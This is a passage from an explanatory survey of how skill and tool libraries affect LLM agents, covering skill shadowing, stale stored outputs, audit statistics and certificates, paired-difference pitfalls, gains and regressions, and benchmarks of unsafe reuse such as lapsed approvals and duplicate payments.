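The same study has evidence that agents can score as well or better on tasks even when more of their tool calls fail. Mak and colleagues also tested a set-up in which the agent writes small programs that call a fixed catalogue of tools. On TheAgentCompany, 65.2% of these calls succeeded, against 93.3% when the agent called the same tools one by one. Yet Opus scored higher with the programs (52.9% against 44.9%), and GPT-5.5 scored about the same (45.1% against 45.3%).

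### Choosing the wrong tool from a large library

An agent can pick the wrong tool even from a library of sound ones. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured how this changes as the library grows. They used SkillsBench tasks and kept only the combinations of task and model in which the task's own skills raised the pass rate by at least 4 points over no skills. This left 38 combinations, 21 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent first had only the task's own skills, and then a library of 52, 102 or 202 skills.

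The pass rate fell by 8 points with 52 skills, 14 points with 102 and 21 points with 202 (95% interval: 15 to 27 points). The study includes only tasks where skills help, so the fall would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of tasks.

A large skill library could make an agent perform worse in two ways. The agent may choose the wrong skill or none, an effect that Song and Wei call skill shadowing. Or it may choose well but work worse because the extra descriptions lengthen its context. To separate these effects, they sorted 2,545 runs by which skills the agent called.

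| Skills the agent called | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Pass rate | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52% | 52.6% | 45% |
| Helpful ones and others | 0% | – | 1.6% | 13% |
| Only others | 0% | – | 7.3% | 8% |
| None | 12.0% | 12% | 38.5% | 7% |

The context effect is how far the overall pass rate would fall if the agent made the same choices as with the small library and only the pass rates for those choices changed. From the rounded figures in the table, this is 0.88 × (52 − 45) + 0.12 × (12 − 7), or about 7 points. The selection effect uses the large library's pass rates and changes only the choices. The agent loses 0.354 × 45 points because it sticks to helpful skills less often and regains about 2.6 points from the runs that moved to the other three rows, a net loss of about 13 points. Song and Wei's own estimates, averaged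 over the 38 combinations, are 7 points for context and 14 for selection.

The interval for the selection effect is 6 to 26 points, so that effect is probably real. Song and Wei describe the context effect as small, but its interval is −13 to 25 points, so their data are also compatible with a context effect as large as the selection effect.

Wrong reuse accounts for only a small part of the selection effect. With 202 skills, the agent called no skill in 38.5% of runs, which is closer to false refusal, and called an unhelpful one in about 9%. The 9% is not an exact count of wrong reuse, because "unhelpful" covers every skill outside the task's own set, and some of these may have been harmless. In one clear case, the task was to count coins in a video game. In all 26 runs that Song and Wei describe, the agent chose a skill for extracting video frames, whose description resembled the request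 more closely than the descriptions of the helpful skills did.

Haiku called no skill in 65.9% of its runs and an unhelpful one in 4.8%. Sonnet called no skill in only 4.5% of its runs and an unhelpful one in 14.0%, about three times Haiku's rate. But among runs in which the agent called a skill, the share that called an unhelpful one was 14.1% for Haiku and 14.7% for Sonnet. Haiku was hardly better at choosing skills, and made fewer bad choices mainly because it called skills less often.

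This split divides up the fall but doesn't prove what caused it, because the runs in each row involve different tasks. With 52 skills, for example, Sonnet passed every run in which it called no skill, presumably because it skipped skills on tasks it could already do. The evidence for Sonnet is also weak, since its total fall was 15 points and the interval that allows for the choice of tasks runs from −11 to 41.

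### Writing down where a tool stops working

Agents often store a procedure that is too specific to the task it came from. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills that agents made from whole tasks with skills they made from single subtasks, using 11 models and three benchmarks. Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and by 4.1 points when written as code, compared with the same agent without skills. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code.

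In the accounts office, a record of how the agent processed one supplier's invoice from start to finish would include that supplier's layout, currency and tax status. A procedure for reading the date contains fewer such details. To check that the skills made the difference, rather than the way the agent worked, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the agent that handles each task whole. That agent performed better with the subtask skills than with its own on all three benchmarks.

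Individual results vary widely around these averages, though. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, whole-task text skills raised Qwen3-235B's score from 7.4% to 18.0%, while whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's from 27.3% to 1.0%.

Another remedy is to store a tool's limits along with its steps. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, call their version boundary-aware skill memory, or BASM. Alongside the goal, the steps and the tools needed, each skill gets four more fields:

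- **Applicability conditions** state when the procedure is safe to use.
- **Risk cues** are signs that a similar-looking task is different.
- **Avoidance rules** list actions or settings to avoid in particular situations.
- **Recovery notes** give a correction to try after a failure.

A language model fills in these fields from logs of earlier work, using failed attempts as evidence of where a procedure fails. For the date reader, a risk cue might be an American address, and an avoidance rule might forbid guessing the order when both numbers are 12 or less. Before the agent acts, BASM compares the proposed call with these fields and can block or revise the call.

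Lin and colleagues first measured how strongly a model favoured a wrong tool just before choosing. In cases where a similar but unsuitable skill was visible, they subtracted the model's best score for a correct choice (the right tool, or no tool) from its best score for a wrong tool. With no stored skills, this margin was 7.31. Two ordinary skills raised it to 10.71, an increase of 47%, and two BASM skills lowered it to 2.26. The margin remained positive, so on average the model still favoured the wrong tool.

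Part of the improvement comes from the added length alone. When Lin and colleagues replaced the limits with other text of the same length, the margin fell to 6.60 in one version and 5.14 in another. These drops are half to two thirds as large as BASM's.

They then compared success rates on AppWorld and on BFCL, a test of choosing and calling functions. "Ordinary skills" here contain only the goal, steps and tools.

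| Model | BFCL: no skills | Ordinary skills | BASM | AppWorld: no skills | Ordinary skills | BASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.9% | 37.4% | 42.5% | 33.3% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.5% | 46.8% | 46.9% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 35.1% | 53.0% | 54.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 23.8 points is for Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, compared with using no skills. The gain over ordinary skills is 10.7 points. For the largest model, the gain over ordinary skills is only 0.4 points on BFCL and 1.8 points (three of 168 tasks) on AppWorld. When requests needed a function that was missing, Qwen3.5-397B did slightly worse with BASM than with ordinary skills (51.5% against 53.0%), even though these requests test exactly the error BASM should prevent. Recorded limits seem to help smaller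 models most, and the evidence that they help strong models is still weak.

A short statement of when to use a skill may not be enough. Lin and colleagues tested skills with applicability conditions but none of the other three fields. On BFCL, these skills did better than ordinary skills for the two smaller models and worse for the two larger ones.

### When the world changes after storage

A tool can also start giving wrong results even if no one changes it. Yun, Min and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TwinHash* using stored outputs of tool calls, such as database lookup results. Their system reuses outputs, not tools, but a tool with a tax rate written into its code goes out of date in the same way when the rate changes.

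TwinHash keeps a counter for every resource that a call reads, such as a file or a database record, and increases it whenever the resource changes. The counter is part of the label on each stored output, so after a change the old output no longer matches new calls. Yun and colleagues replayed logged agent work while other users or programs altered the data. A version that tracked only an agent's own changes returned outdated results in up to 66% of its database reuses and up to 93% of its file reuses. The version with counters returned no outdated results, provided that notice of each change arrived before the next read that depended on it.

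Many changes happen without any such notification. Yun and colleagues repeated a set of web searches over 65 days and found that 28.6% of the queries returned different results. Within a single task, 97% of repeated searches gave identical results, so the team reuses web results only within the task that produced them. A change to a supplier's invoice layout is more like a change on the web than one in the database, because nobody notifies the accounts office.

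### Auditing a random share of reuses

Once an agent is deployed, its owner can estimate wrong reuse by checking a random sample of reuses. TwinHash reruns 5% of its reused calls in the background. If a fresh output differs from the stored one, it stops reusing that tool's outputs until the tool's next version.

According to Yun and colleagues, giving each reuse a 5% chance of an audit finds a faulty tool within 20 wrong reuses on average. Suppose each wrong reuse is audited with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *E* be the average number of wrong reuses up to and including the first one audited. The first wrong reuse adds one to the count. With probability 1 − *p* it is not audited, and an average of *E* more follow. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.05, *E* = 20.

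The audit can take much longer than average to catch a fault. Half the time it does so by the 14th wrong reuse, but in about one case in twenty it takes more than 58. A tool that is wrong only occasionally also runs for much longer before anyone notices. In the ledger, 45 of 530 reuses were wrong, so the first catch would come after about 236 reuses on average, or 1/(0.05 × 45/530). A 5% audit would have a 10% chance (0.95 to the power of 45) of missing all 45.

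Rerunning the same tool finds only some faults. It works for TwinHash, where a stored output may no longer match a fresh one. But the date reader returns 3 April every time, so a second run wouldn't reveal the error. If a tool was wrong from the start or doesn't fit the task, the audit has to compare its output with an independent answer, which could come from a clerk, a trusted checker or redoing the task without the tool. If that comparison catches only 80% of wrong results, it takes an average of 25 wrong reuses to detect the fault, instead of 20. Audits of the payment tool also have to run in a test copy of the system.

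Detecting a fault takes fewer audits than measuring its rate. A 5% audit of 530 reuses covers about 27. If 2 of these are wrong, the estimated rate is 7.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 23%. If none is wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The office would need to audit about 300 reuses and find none wrong to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The office has to choose audits at random, because a clerk who checks only suspicious invoices will find a higher error rate than the true one. It can still audit new or risky tools more often if it records the probability of each audit and counts each error as 1 divided by that probability. An error found in an audit that had a 5% chance of happening then counts as 20 errors, and one from an audit with a 50% chance counts as 2.

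### Certificates for stored tools

Audit results can also determine when an agent may start trusting a stored procedure and when it should stop. Many systems use a simple vote that adds a point for each success and subtracts one for each failure. Zhou and colleagues show that this works badly when a change makes only some of a procedure's answers wrong.

If a procedure's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, it still succeeds three times as often as it fails, so its vote count keeps climbing. A better rule scores each result by the logarithm of how likely it is after the change relative to before. A failure is 5 times as likely (25% against 5%), which scores +1.61, and a success is 0.79 times as likely (75% against 95%), which scores −0.24. One failure should therefore count about as much as seven successes. With scores rescaled to +7 for a failure and −1 for a success, the average score per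 use is −0.6 before the change and +1 after it, so the total soon reaches the level that triggers an alarm.

Zhou and colleagues tested such rules with five open models that answered questions about facts the researchers kept editing. At the end of the test, about half of 156 outdated procedures were still in service under the vote-counting rules, compared with 2% under the weighted rule.

A new procedure first runs in the background while the agent still answers by fresh reasoning. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each audited question, bets part of it that the stored procedure will do better than fresh reasoning, counting both correct answers and steps saved. Once the stake reaches 20, the procedure has its certificate and the agent starts to rely on it. If the procedure is no better than fresh reasoning, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that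 it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the evaluator looks at the stake after every result.

In one example, a procedure was certified after 33 audited answers. An edit then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the weighted rule retired it on the fourth audited answer after the edit. It gave 29 outdated answers in total. Under vote counting, the same procedure stayed in use to the end and gave 2,427 outdated answers.

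The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An exact verifier judges each audited answer, as when a program runs a database query or a unit test.
- The audits are random, with known probabilities.
- The system receives notice of every change that matters, including changes in how well fresh reasoning works.

When all notices went missing in the tests, outdated answers rose from 0 to between 42 and 85 per 10,000 questions, depending on the model. That was still 7 to 13.5 times fewer than with vote counters, but the full guarantee no longer applied. All five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

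A certificate means that a procedure is worth more than fresh reasoning, not that it is nearly always right. In these tests, about 10% to 11% of the answers from trusted procedures were wrong. That may be acceptable for an agent whose fresh work is poor, but an accounts office would probably want a stricter standard.

Caution can reduce accuracy when changes are mild. On a timeline of real edits to Wikidata, a public database of facts, only about 3% of a procedure's answers changed in a typical year. Vote counters left more outdated procedures in use there than certificates without automatic retirement after edits, but were 3.5 points more accurate overall because they started using stored procedures sooner.

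Rarely used tools may never get a certificate. Zhou and colleagues' formula requires about 21 audited uses to distinguish a tool that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, at a 5% risk of error. If 5% of uses are audited, that takes roughly 420 uses. If the office runs a tool 100 times a year and suppliers change their layouts every year, the tool will usually be out of date before it has been audited enough times.

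## Whether reuse caused the result

A label for fit shows whether the agent used a suitable tool, but not whether the tool changed the outcome. The date reader may have misread an American invoice that would have failed anyway because its total was smudged. Similarly, a British invoice that came out right might have done so without the date reader.

In the ledger, 456 of the 530 invoices with a reused tool ended in useful success (86%), against 329 of the 470 where the agent declined the tool (70%). The tools may not account for all of this 16-point difference, because the gate decided which invoices went into each group, and a familiar layout probably makes an invoice both easier to match with a tool and easier to enter. To measure what the library contributes, the office has to run the same invoices with the library switched off. If that run produced 740 useful successes instead of 785,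 the library would have added 4.5 points to the overall success rate.

Agents can succeed without using the right tool. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) gave two agents SkillsBench tasks with a pool of skills that always included the right one. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of skill use that went to the right skill fell from 29.6% to 3.3% on average, but task success changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

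### The total effect of a library

The same agent can succeed on an invoice in one run and fail on it in the next. The effect of a library is therefore a difference between success rates over many runs. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the agent's success rate on task *x* with the library on, and *p*₀(*x*) its success rate with the library off. The total effect over *n* tasks is

*T* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*₁(*x*) − *p*₀(*x*)]

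where Σ means the sum over all the tasks. If an invoice succeeds in three of three runs with the library and two of three without it, its estimated difference is one third, and *T* is the average of these differences. A single run each way gives an unbiased estimate for a task, but a very rough one.

The total effect includes everything that changes when the library is on, such as the descriptions in the agent's context, the time spent searching and the extra computation. All of this belongs in the answer if the office is deciding whether to switch the library on as it stands. (An equal-budget comparison, which asks whether the same computation would do more good elsewhere, is a separate exercise.)

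Zhang distinguishes this decision from two others that evaluations often mix up with it.

| Decision | Comparison | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Should the office switch the library on? | The same tasks with the library on and off | Which tools produced the effect, and how |
| Which of two gates is better? | The same tasks, agent and library with each gate in turn | Whether either gate beats having no library |
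| Should the agent load this tool now? | Two copies of one run from this point, one with the tool loaded and one without | Whether a gate that follows such answers helps overall |

A new gate might raise useful success from 76% to 78.5% while the agent scores 80% with no library. The new gate is better than the old one, but the office should still switch the library off.

The third decision needs the most elaborate test. The evaluator has to restore the whole state of the run, including files and outside systems, then continue two copies, one with the tool loaded and one without, under the same rule and with the same remaining budget. The value of loading the tool is the difference in success minus a weight times the difference in all later costs. If loading raises the chance of success by 0.1 but the weighted cost by 0.2, its value is −0.1 and the agent should not load the tool. Old logs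 can't simply replace this test, because agents may load tools more often in runs that are already going badly. Randomizing whether the tool is loaded at the decision point would solve that problem. The closest attempt Zhang found is SkillApt, a gate that bases its decision on the task's question rather than on the state of the run partway through.

### What curated skills add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested the first decision on 87 practical tasks, with and without skills curated by human experts. They ran each task three times under each condition with 18 combinations of model and harness, for 9,396 runs in all. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

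The gain depends on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in the Claude Code harness and 11.1 in OpenHands. The gain also varies by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 9.7 in mathematics and operations research.

Li and colleagues counted the results soundly. They kept the denominator at 87 tasks with three runs each, reran attempts they could not score, and counted a timeout as a failure if no valid run replaced it. But they rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, which probably makes the average effect larger than it would be on ordinary work.

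Each task also came with its own folder of relevant skills, whereas an agent with a shared library has to find the right one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition. Pass rates were highest when the agent was told to load the curated skills. They fell substantially when the agent had to decide whether to load them, and then pick them out from among unrelated skills. The 16.6-point gain is therefore good evidence that well-chosen instructions help, but weaker evidence that giving an agent a large shared library would.

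Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered their scores. On three combinations, the agent first wrote skills and then worked with only those. It scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points below its baseline without skills, while curated skills added 18 to 25 points on the same three. An audit of the runs found three causes: some agents never found the skills they had written, writing skills took effort that some needed for the task, and some followed skills that were wrong but confidently worded. This is a harsh test of reuse, because a skill used for only one task can't make up for the work of writing it.

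Other tests of self-written skills give milder results. In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), self-written skills lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SkillsBench tasks by 1.6 points but raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2. Human-written skills raised both by 19 to 20 points. An earlier version of SkillsBench, which Jiang and colleagues describe, found an average loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills over seven combinations. The starting pass rate in that version was also lower, at 24.3%, and curated skills raised it to 40.6%. The benefit of expert skills is much better established than any general effect, good or bad, of self-written ones.

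### Why the tasks where a tool was used mislead

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, measured how far wrong the simple comparison of used and unused can go. They gave 17 models programming and maths problems, along with a small library of nine coding skills or eight maths skills. The model could search the library up to three times per problem, and each search put the full text of the three best matches into its context. Cho and Park then computed two figures:

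- **Retrieval lift** is the success rate on problems where the model retrieved a skill minus the rate on the other problems, all with the library on.
- **The paired difference** covers only the problems where the model retrieved a skill, and subtracts its success rate on them without the library from its rate with it.

On a sample of 80 maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B had a retrieval lift of +14.2 points and a paired difference of −39.4 points. It retrieved skills mostly on problems it could already solve, and did much worse on them than without the library.

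Thirteen models had enough data to compare the lift with the paired difference on four samples, three from one programming benchmark and one from another. The two figures had opposite signs for 5, 6, 3 and 3 of the 13 models, or 17 of 52 cases. The lift was positive and the paired difference negative in 10 of these cases, and the reverse was true in the other 7, so the lift can err in either direction. Some disagreements are too small to mean much, such as GLM4-32B's +1.8 against −1.4.

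The paired difference removes one bias by comparing each problem with itself, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance within each problem. Zhang shows this with a coin. Suppose all tasks are equally hard and a coin toss decides each run, with heads meaning success, so the tool makes no difference. If the agent happens to use the tool exactly when the coin shows heads, every run with the tool succeeds and every run without it fails.

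The evaluator now takes the runs where the agent used the tool and pairs each with a separate run without the library. All the runs with the tool succeeded, and half of their partners did, so the paired difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The useless tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 points. If both runs in a pair depend on the same coin, both succeed and the difference is 0, which is correct. If the agent instead uses the tool only when its coin shows tails, separate coins give a difference of −0.5, and the tool appears to lower the success rate by 50 points. Real agents can also use tools when a run is already going badly, for example by searching the library only after an early mistake.

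Zhang splits the paired difference *D* into three parts:

*D* = *A* + *L*₁ − *L*₀

- ***A*** is the library's average effect on these tasks, with each task weighted by how often the agent uses a tool on it.
- ***L*₁** is the luck of the selected runs with the library, meaning how far they beat or fell short of the agent's usual success rate on the same tasks with the library on.
- ***L*₀** is the luck of their partners, measured in the same way with the library off.

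In the coin example, *A* is 0 and *L*₁ is 0.5. With separate coins, *L*₀ is 0, so the result includes all of *L*₁. With a shared coin, *L*₀ is also 0.5 and cancels *L*₁.

Cho and Park gave both runs of each pair the same random seed, but nobody knows whether this exposes the two runs to the same chance variation. Only one of the two prompts describes the search tool, so the same random numbers can lead to quite different runs. Cho and Park present the paired difference as a signal about their own protocol, not as an unbiased causal effect.

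Their control experiments leave the same doubt. For two models with strongly negative results, they replaced the retrieved skills with other text.

| Text returned by the search | Paired difference, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Paired difference, Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Real skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Deliberately wrong content | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Meaningless filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

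Bad advice can't be the only cause of the loss, since filler text also produces a loss. Searching and reading extra text may disrupt the model's work, or models may search more in runs that are already going wrong. A GPT-5.5 annotator examined the cases where a model failed only with the library on, and its most common finding was no clear sign that the model had used the retrieved skill.

Even *A* does not isolate the effect of loading a tool, because the tool descriptions in the prompt can also affect results. If the descriptions improve every task while the tools themselves are useless, *A* is still positive.

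The total effect avoids the problem of selection because it keeps every task. Let *u* be the share of tasks where the agent used a tool. Then

*T* = *u* × *D*(used) + (1 − *u*) × *D*(unused)

In the coin example with separate coins, the agent uses the tool in half the runs. The difference is +0.5 where it used the tool and −0.5 where it didn't, so *T* = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0. The total is right even though both subgroup figures are badly wrong. An evaluator who reports a subgroup figure should also report *u* and *T*, so that readers can work out the figure for the other subgroup.

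### Gains and regressions

When each task is run once with the library and once without it, a task that passes only with the library is a gain, and one that passes only without it is a regression. The change in the success rate is gains minus regressions, divided by the number of tasks. In the invoice office, a manager would want to know whether the 45 extra successes came from 50 gains and 5 regressions or from 120 gains and 75 regressions.

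In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted gains and regressions on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits. Three agents did each task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. Compared with the runs without skills, the libraries produced 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. The table gives the range over the three libraries.

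| Agent's model and tasks | Tasks where it opened a skill | Gains | Regressions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spreadsheets | 49–81% | 59–66 | 16–20 | 43–47 |
| MiniMax M2.7, spreadsheets | 5–14% | 45–62 | 35–41 | 4–27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spreadsheets | 0–1% | 28–30 | 23–27 | 3–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents | 34–45% | 10–12 | 2–7 | 5–8 |
| MiniMax M2.7, documents | 73–91% | 14–16 | 6–13 | 1–9 |
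| GPT-5.4 mini, documents | 99–100% | 11–17 | 9–15 | 2–3 |

All 18 net effects are positive, but only the three for Sonnet on spreadsheets, of 11 to 12 points, remain significant after correction for 18 comparisons. Tank and Nama built the libraries from failures in the runs without skills and then reran the same benchmarks, so the gains could be smaller on new tasks.

GPT-5.4 mini almost never opened a skill in the spreadsheet tests, and its gains and regressions nearly balance, so the differences look like ordinary variation between runs. The skill descriptions alone may still have had some effect. In one of Tank and Nama's cases, Sonnet calculated an average customs-duty rate correctly without skills, but gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, even though it never opened a skill. This suggests that the descriptions affected the answer, but all three comparisons share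 one run without skills, and that run's correct answer may have been lucky. Tank and Nama, whose study has no descriptions-only condition, recommend testing three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with the full skills.

Grader errors can also create regressions. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 spreadsheet regressions to a grader that could not calculate certain formulas and marked correct answers wrong.

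### Why regressions are not the share of tasks harmed

Suppose two identical agents each succeed half the time on every task, and their runs are independent. Of 100 tasks, about 25 pass with both agents, 25 fail with both, 25 pass only with the second (gains) and 25 pass only with the first (regressions). The regression rate is 25%, even though the second agent is no worse than the first. If the two runs always had the same outcome, the rate would be 0%, and if they always had opposite outcomes, it would be 50%.

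If runs are independent, the expected regression rate is the average over tasks of *p*₀(*x*) × (1 − *p*₁(*x*)), the chance of passing without the library times the chance of failing with it. If the library had no effect and the agent passed every task 90% of the time, this rate would be 9%. It would be 0 if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. An evaluator can estimate this background rate by running the agent twice without the library and counting the tasks that pass in the first run but fail in the second. This estimates how many regressions to expect from chance, but doesn't identify which tasks the library harmed.

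Repeating each task a few times doesn't solve the problem either. If the same two identical agents each run every task three times, each agent's number of successes on a task is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. They tie with probability (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64 = 20/64. The remaining 44/64 splits evenly, so the second agent scores lower on 22/64 of the tasks, or 34%. An evaluator who counts the tasks with a lower score would report that performance fell on about a third of them.

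Adding more tasks only brings the estimate closer to 34%. More runs per task can even make it worse, raising it to 41% with ten runs each, because ties become rarer. The earlier version of SkillsBench found that 16 of 84 tasks had lower scores with skills, and some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

Zhang addresses this by calculating a confidence interval for each task's change in success rate and choosing a margin, such as 5 points, below which a drop doesn't matter. With that margin, a task is confidently degraded if its whole interval lies below −5 points, and possibly degraded if any part of it does. If every interval contains its task's true change, the true share of degraded tasks lies between the confidently degraded share and the possibly degraded share. The intervals have to be wide enough to hold for all the tasks together, because about five of every 100 ordinary 95%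 intervals will miss the true change.

This method doesn't overstate the evidence, but it is nearly useless with only three runs per task with stored tools and three without, because it classes almost every task as possibly degraded and none as confidently degraded. Even if a task goes from always passing to always failing, distinguishing that drop from chance among 100 tasks takes eight runs under each condition, using Fisher's exact test with a correction for the number of tasks. Zhang found no study in his sample that reports the share of tasks possibly degraded or the share confidently degraded. The published regression counts therefore do not establish how many tasks stored tools make worse.

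### Testing a skill before trusting it

Gains and regressions can still help an owner decide whether to deploy a particular skill. In *SKILLGEN*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a skill from logs of successful and failed runs, then tests the skill by comparing results on a separate set of tasks with and without it. The system revises the skill over several rounds, picks the version with the highest number of gains minus regressions, and deploys it only if that number reaches a threshold.

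On new tasks, 50 of 80 combinations of model and test set improved, 25 stayed the same and 5 got worse. The unchanged ones probably include cases where no skill passed the threshold. The average gain per model ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points.

Revising a skill did not reliably improve it. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. The 8.1 figure is probably too high, because Ma and colleagues picked the best version using the same tasks they measured it on. On new tasks, the gain averaged about 5 points across the eight models.

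Ma and colleagues also gave skills written with one model to another, in 120 comparisons of 100 new tasks each. The second model scored at least as high with the skill as without it in 70% of the comparisons, and more than 5 points higher in 42%. It scored lower with the skill in the other 30%. The 70% includes skills that had failed the threshold, which the researchers counted as having no effect.

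Many of these differences could be due to chance. If 20 of 100 tasks change outcome between the two runs, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 percentage points. The results support trying a skill on another model, but the office should retest its skills whenever it changes models.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Running every task several times with and without the library can cost more than the library saves, especially if people have to check the results. Tools that act on the world, such as the payment tool, also need a test copy, which adds to the cost.

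A small pilot can still settle the first decision if the effect is large. Suppose the office picks 100 invoices at random, runs each once with the library and once without, and finds 14 gains and 6 regressions. The estimated effect is +8 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 17. Serious overall harm is unlikely, but the office can't yet be sure the library helps. An effect as large as SkillsBench's 16.6 points would show up clearly in a pilot of this size.

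If the office has capacity for 300 pairs of runs, it will learn more about the total effect by running 300 invoices once with the library and once without than by running 100 invoices three times each way. Repeating an invoice reduces random variation in the estimate for that invoice but adds no information about other invoices. The office should save repeated pairs for the few kinds of invoice where it suspects harm, and run some invoices twice without the library to measure the background rate of regressions.

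The office can also experiment without extra runs by switching the library off for a random tenth of its live invoices. With 900 invoices processed with the library, 100 without it, and success rates of 75% to 80%, the interval for the difference is about 9 points either way, nearly as narrow as in the pilot. The office has to choose the invoices at random before the agent sees them, or the comparison will have the same flaw as the ledger's comparison of 86% with 70%.

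## Unsafe reuse

Unsafe reuse can pass every check on the result, so to count it, an evaluator needs a list of the changes the agent was allowed to make and a log of the changes it made.

Unsafe reuse takes four main forms. An agent may apply an old approval to a new case, repeat an action that should happen only once, change something outside the request, or combine tools that are safe separately but not together.

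### An old approval on a new case

The accounts office's agent may be able to pay invoice B with the approval for invoice A, depending on how the software stores approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) separates the point where a user's decision creates a stored permission from the later point where the software checks that permission to decide whether to ask again. If the stored record contains only "payments approved", the software will let invoice B through as well.

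A safer record ties the approval to one action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a record that specifies who may do what, to which item, with which details and for how long. It also includes a version number for the permissions in force at the time. When those permissions change, the system raises the number and rejects older approvals, much as TwinHash's counters retire outdated outputs. For a payment, the details would include the invoice number, supplier, amount and bank account, and changing any of them would require a new approval.

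A test of this failure has to check whether the approval is still valid when the agent acts. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) includes cases in which an approval was valid earlier but has lapsed by the time the agent shares a confidential file. In a similar case in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), the system passes only if it denies the action, changes nothing and records the denial. Without that record, a blocked payment looks the same as one the agent never tried.

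An agent can also make a permitted change without checking that it is permitted. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund one charge but looks up another with the same amount. The refund may be correct, but only by luck. This is not unsafe reuse if the refund was permitted and did no harm, but it is still worth reporting separately because the same habit will cause harm when the two charges differ.

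The benchmark has 656 cases and tracks which facts the agent established about which item before it acted. The best of ten combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, met every requirement in 67.2% of cases. It judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to give a verdict, but met every requirement in 60.3% of cases when it had to investigate and carry out a single action itself. The other 39.7% includes cases where the agent stopped too early, so it is not a rate of unsafe actions. Still, the gap between judging and acting suggests that asking an agent whether an approval applies is a poor test of whether it will check before paying.

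### The same action twice

Suppose an agent sends a payment to a supplier and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, so the supplier gets paid twice. A stored tool that retries after every error can repeat this mistake in every task that uses it.

An agent can have a high success rate even if it often duplicates actions. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested one model on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking succeeded at recording an invoice in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. When the agent checked whether the first attempt had worked before retrying, duplicates fell to 20% of runs, while success rose by one run, to 100%.

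Duplicates fell in all six settings, although two of the reductions narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. The 76% is mostly due to a bad retry rule, since the prompt told the agent not to check.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) separated the ability to do a task from the ability to recover from a fault. It ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment's faulty runs, the service made the requested change but its confirmation was lost. Two small open models attempted 12 workflows under three recovery methods, for 2,880 pairs of runs.

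| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the fault | 2,406 of 2,880 | 83.5% |
| Success with the fault, all pairs | 1,124 of 2,880 | 39.0% |
| Success with the fault, where the agent succeeded without it | 1,124 of 2,406 | 46.7% |
| Duplicates when the software simply retried | 512 of 960 | 53.3% |

The third row leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do even without a fault. Including them would make an agent that is bad at the tasks also look bad at recovering from faults.

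Measures of harm should include trials that the agent could not complete even without the fault, because a weak agent's duplicate payment costs as much as a strong agent's. In a later experiment with two newer models, where the fault struck before the service had changed anything, Sah and colleagues found duplicates in about 4% of all 3,840 trials. All of these came from a storage workflow that the agents never completed without the fault, so the 3,028 trials that the agent could do without the fault had no duplicates. The main duplicate rate in *UndoBench* therefore covers all trials.

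The most reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so that the service can recognise the repeat and act only once. In the main experiment, only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported such keys. Sah and colleagues also tested the two newer models with support added to all 12. On tasks the agents could complete without the fault, their success rate with the fault rose from 33% to 97%, and there were no duplicates.

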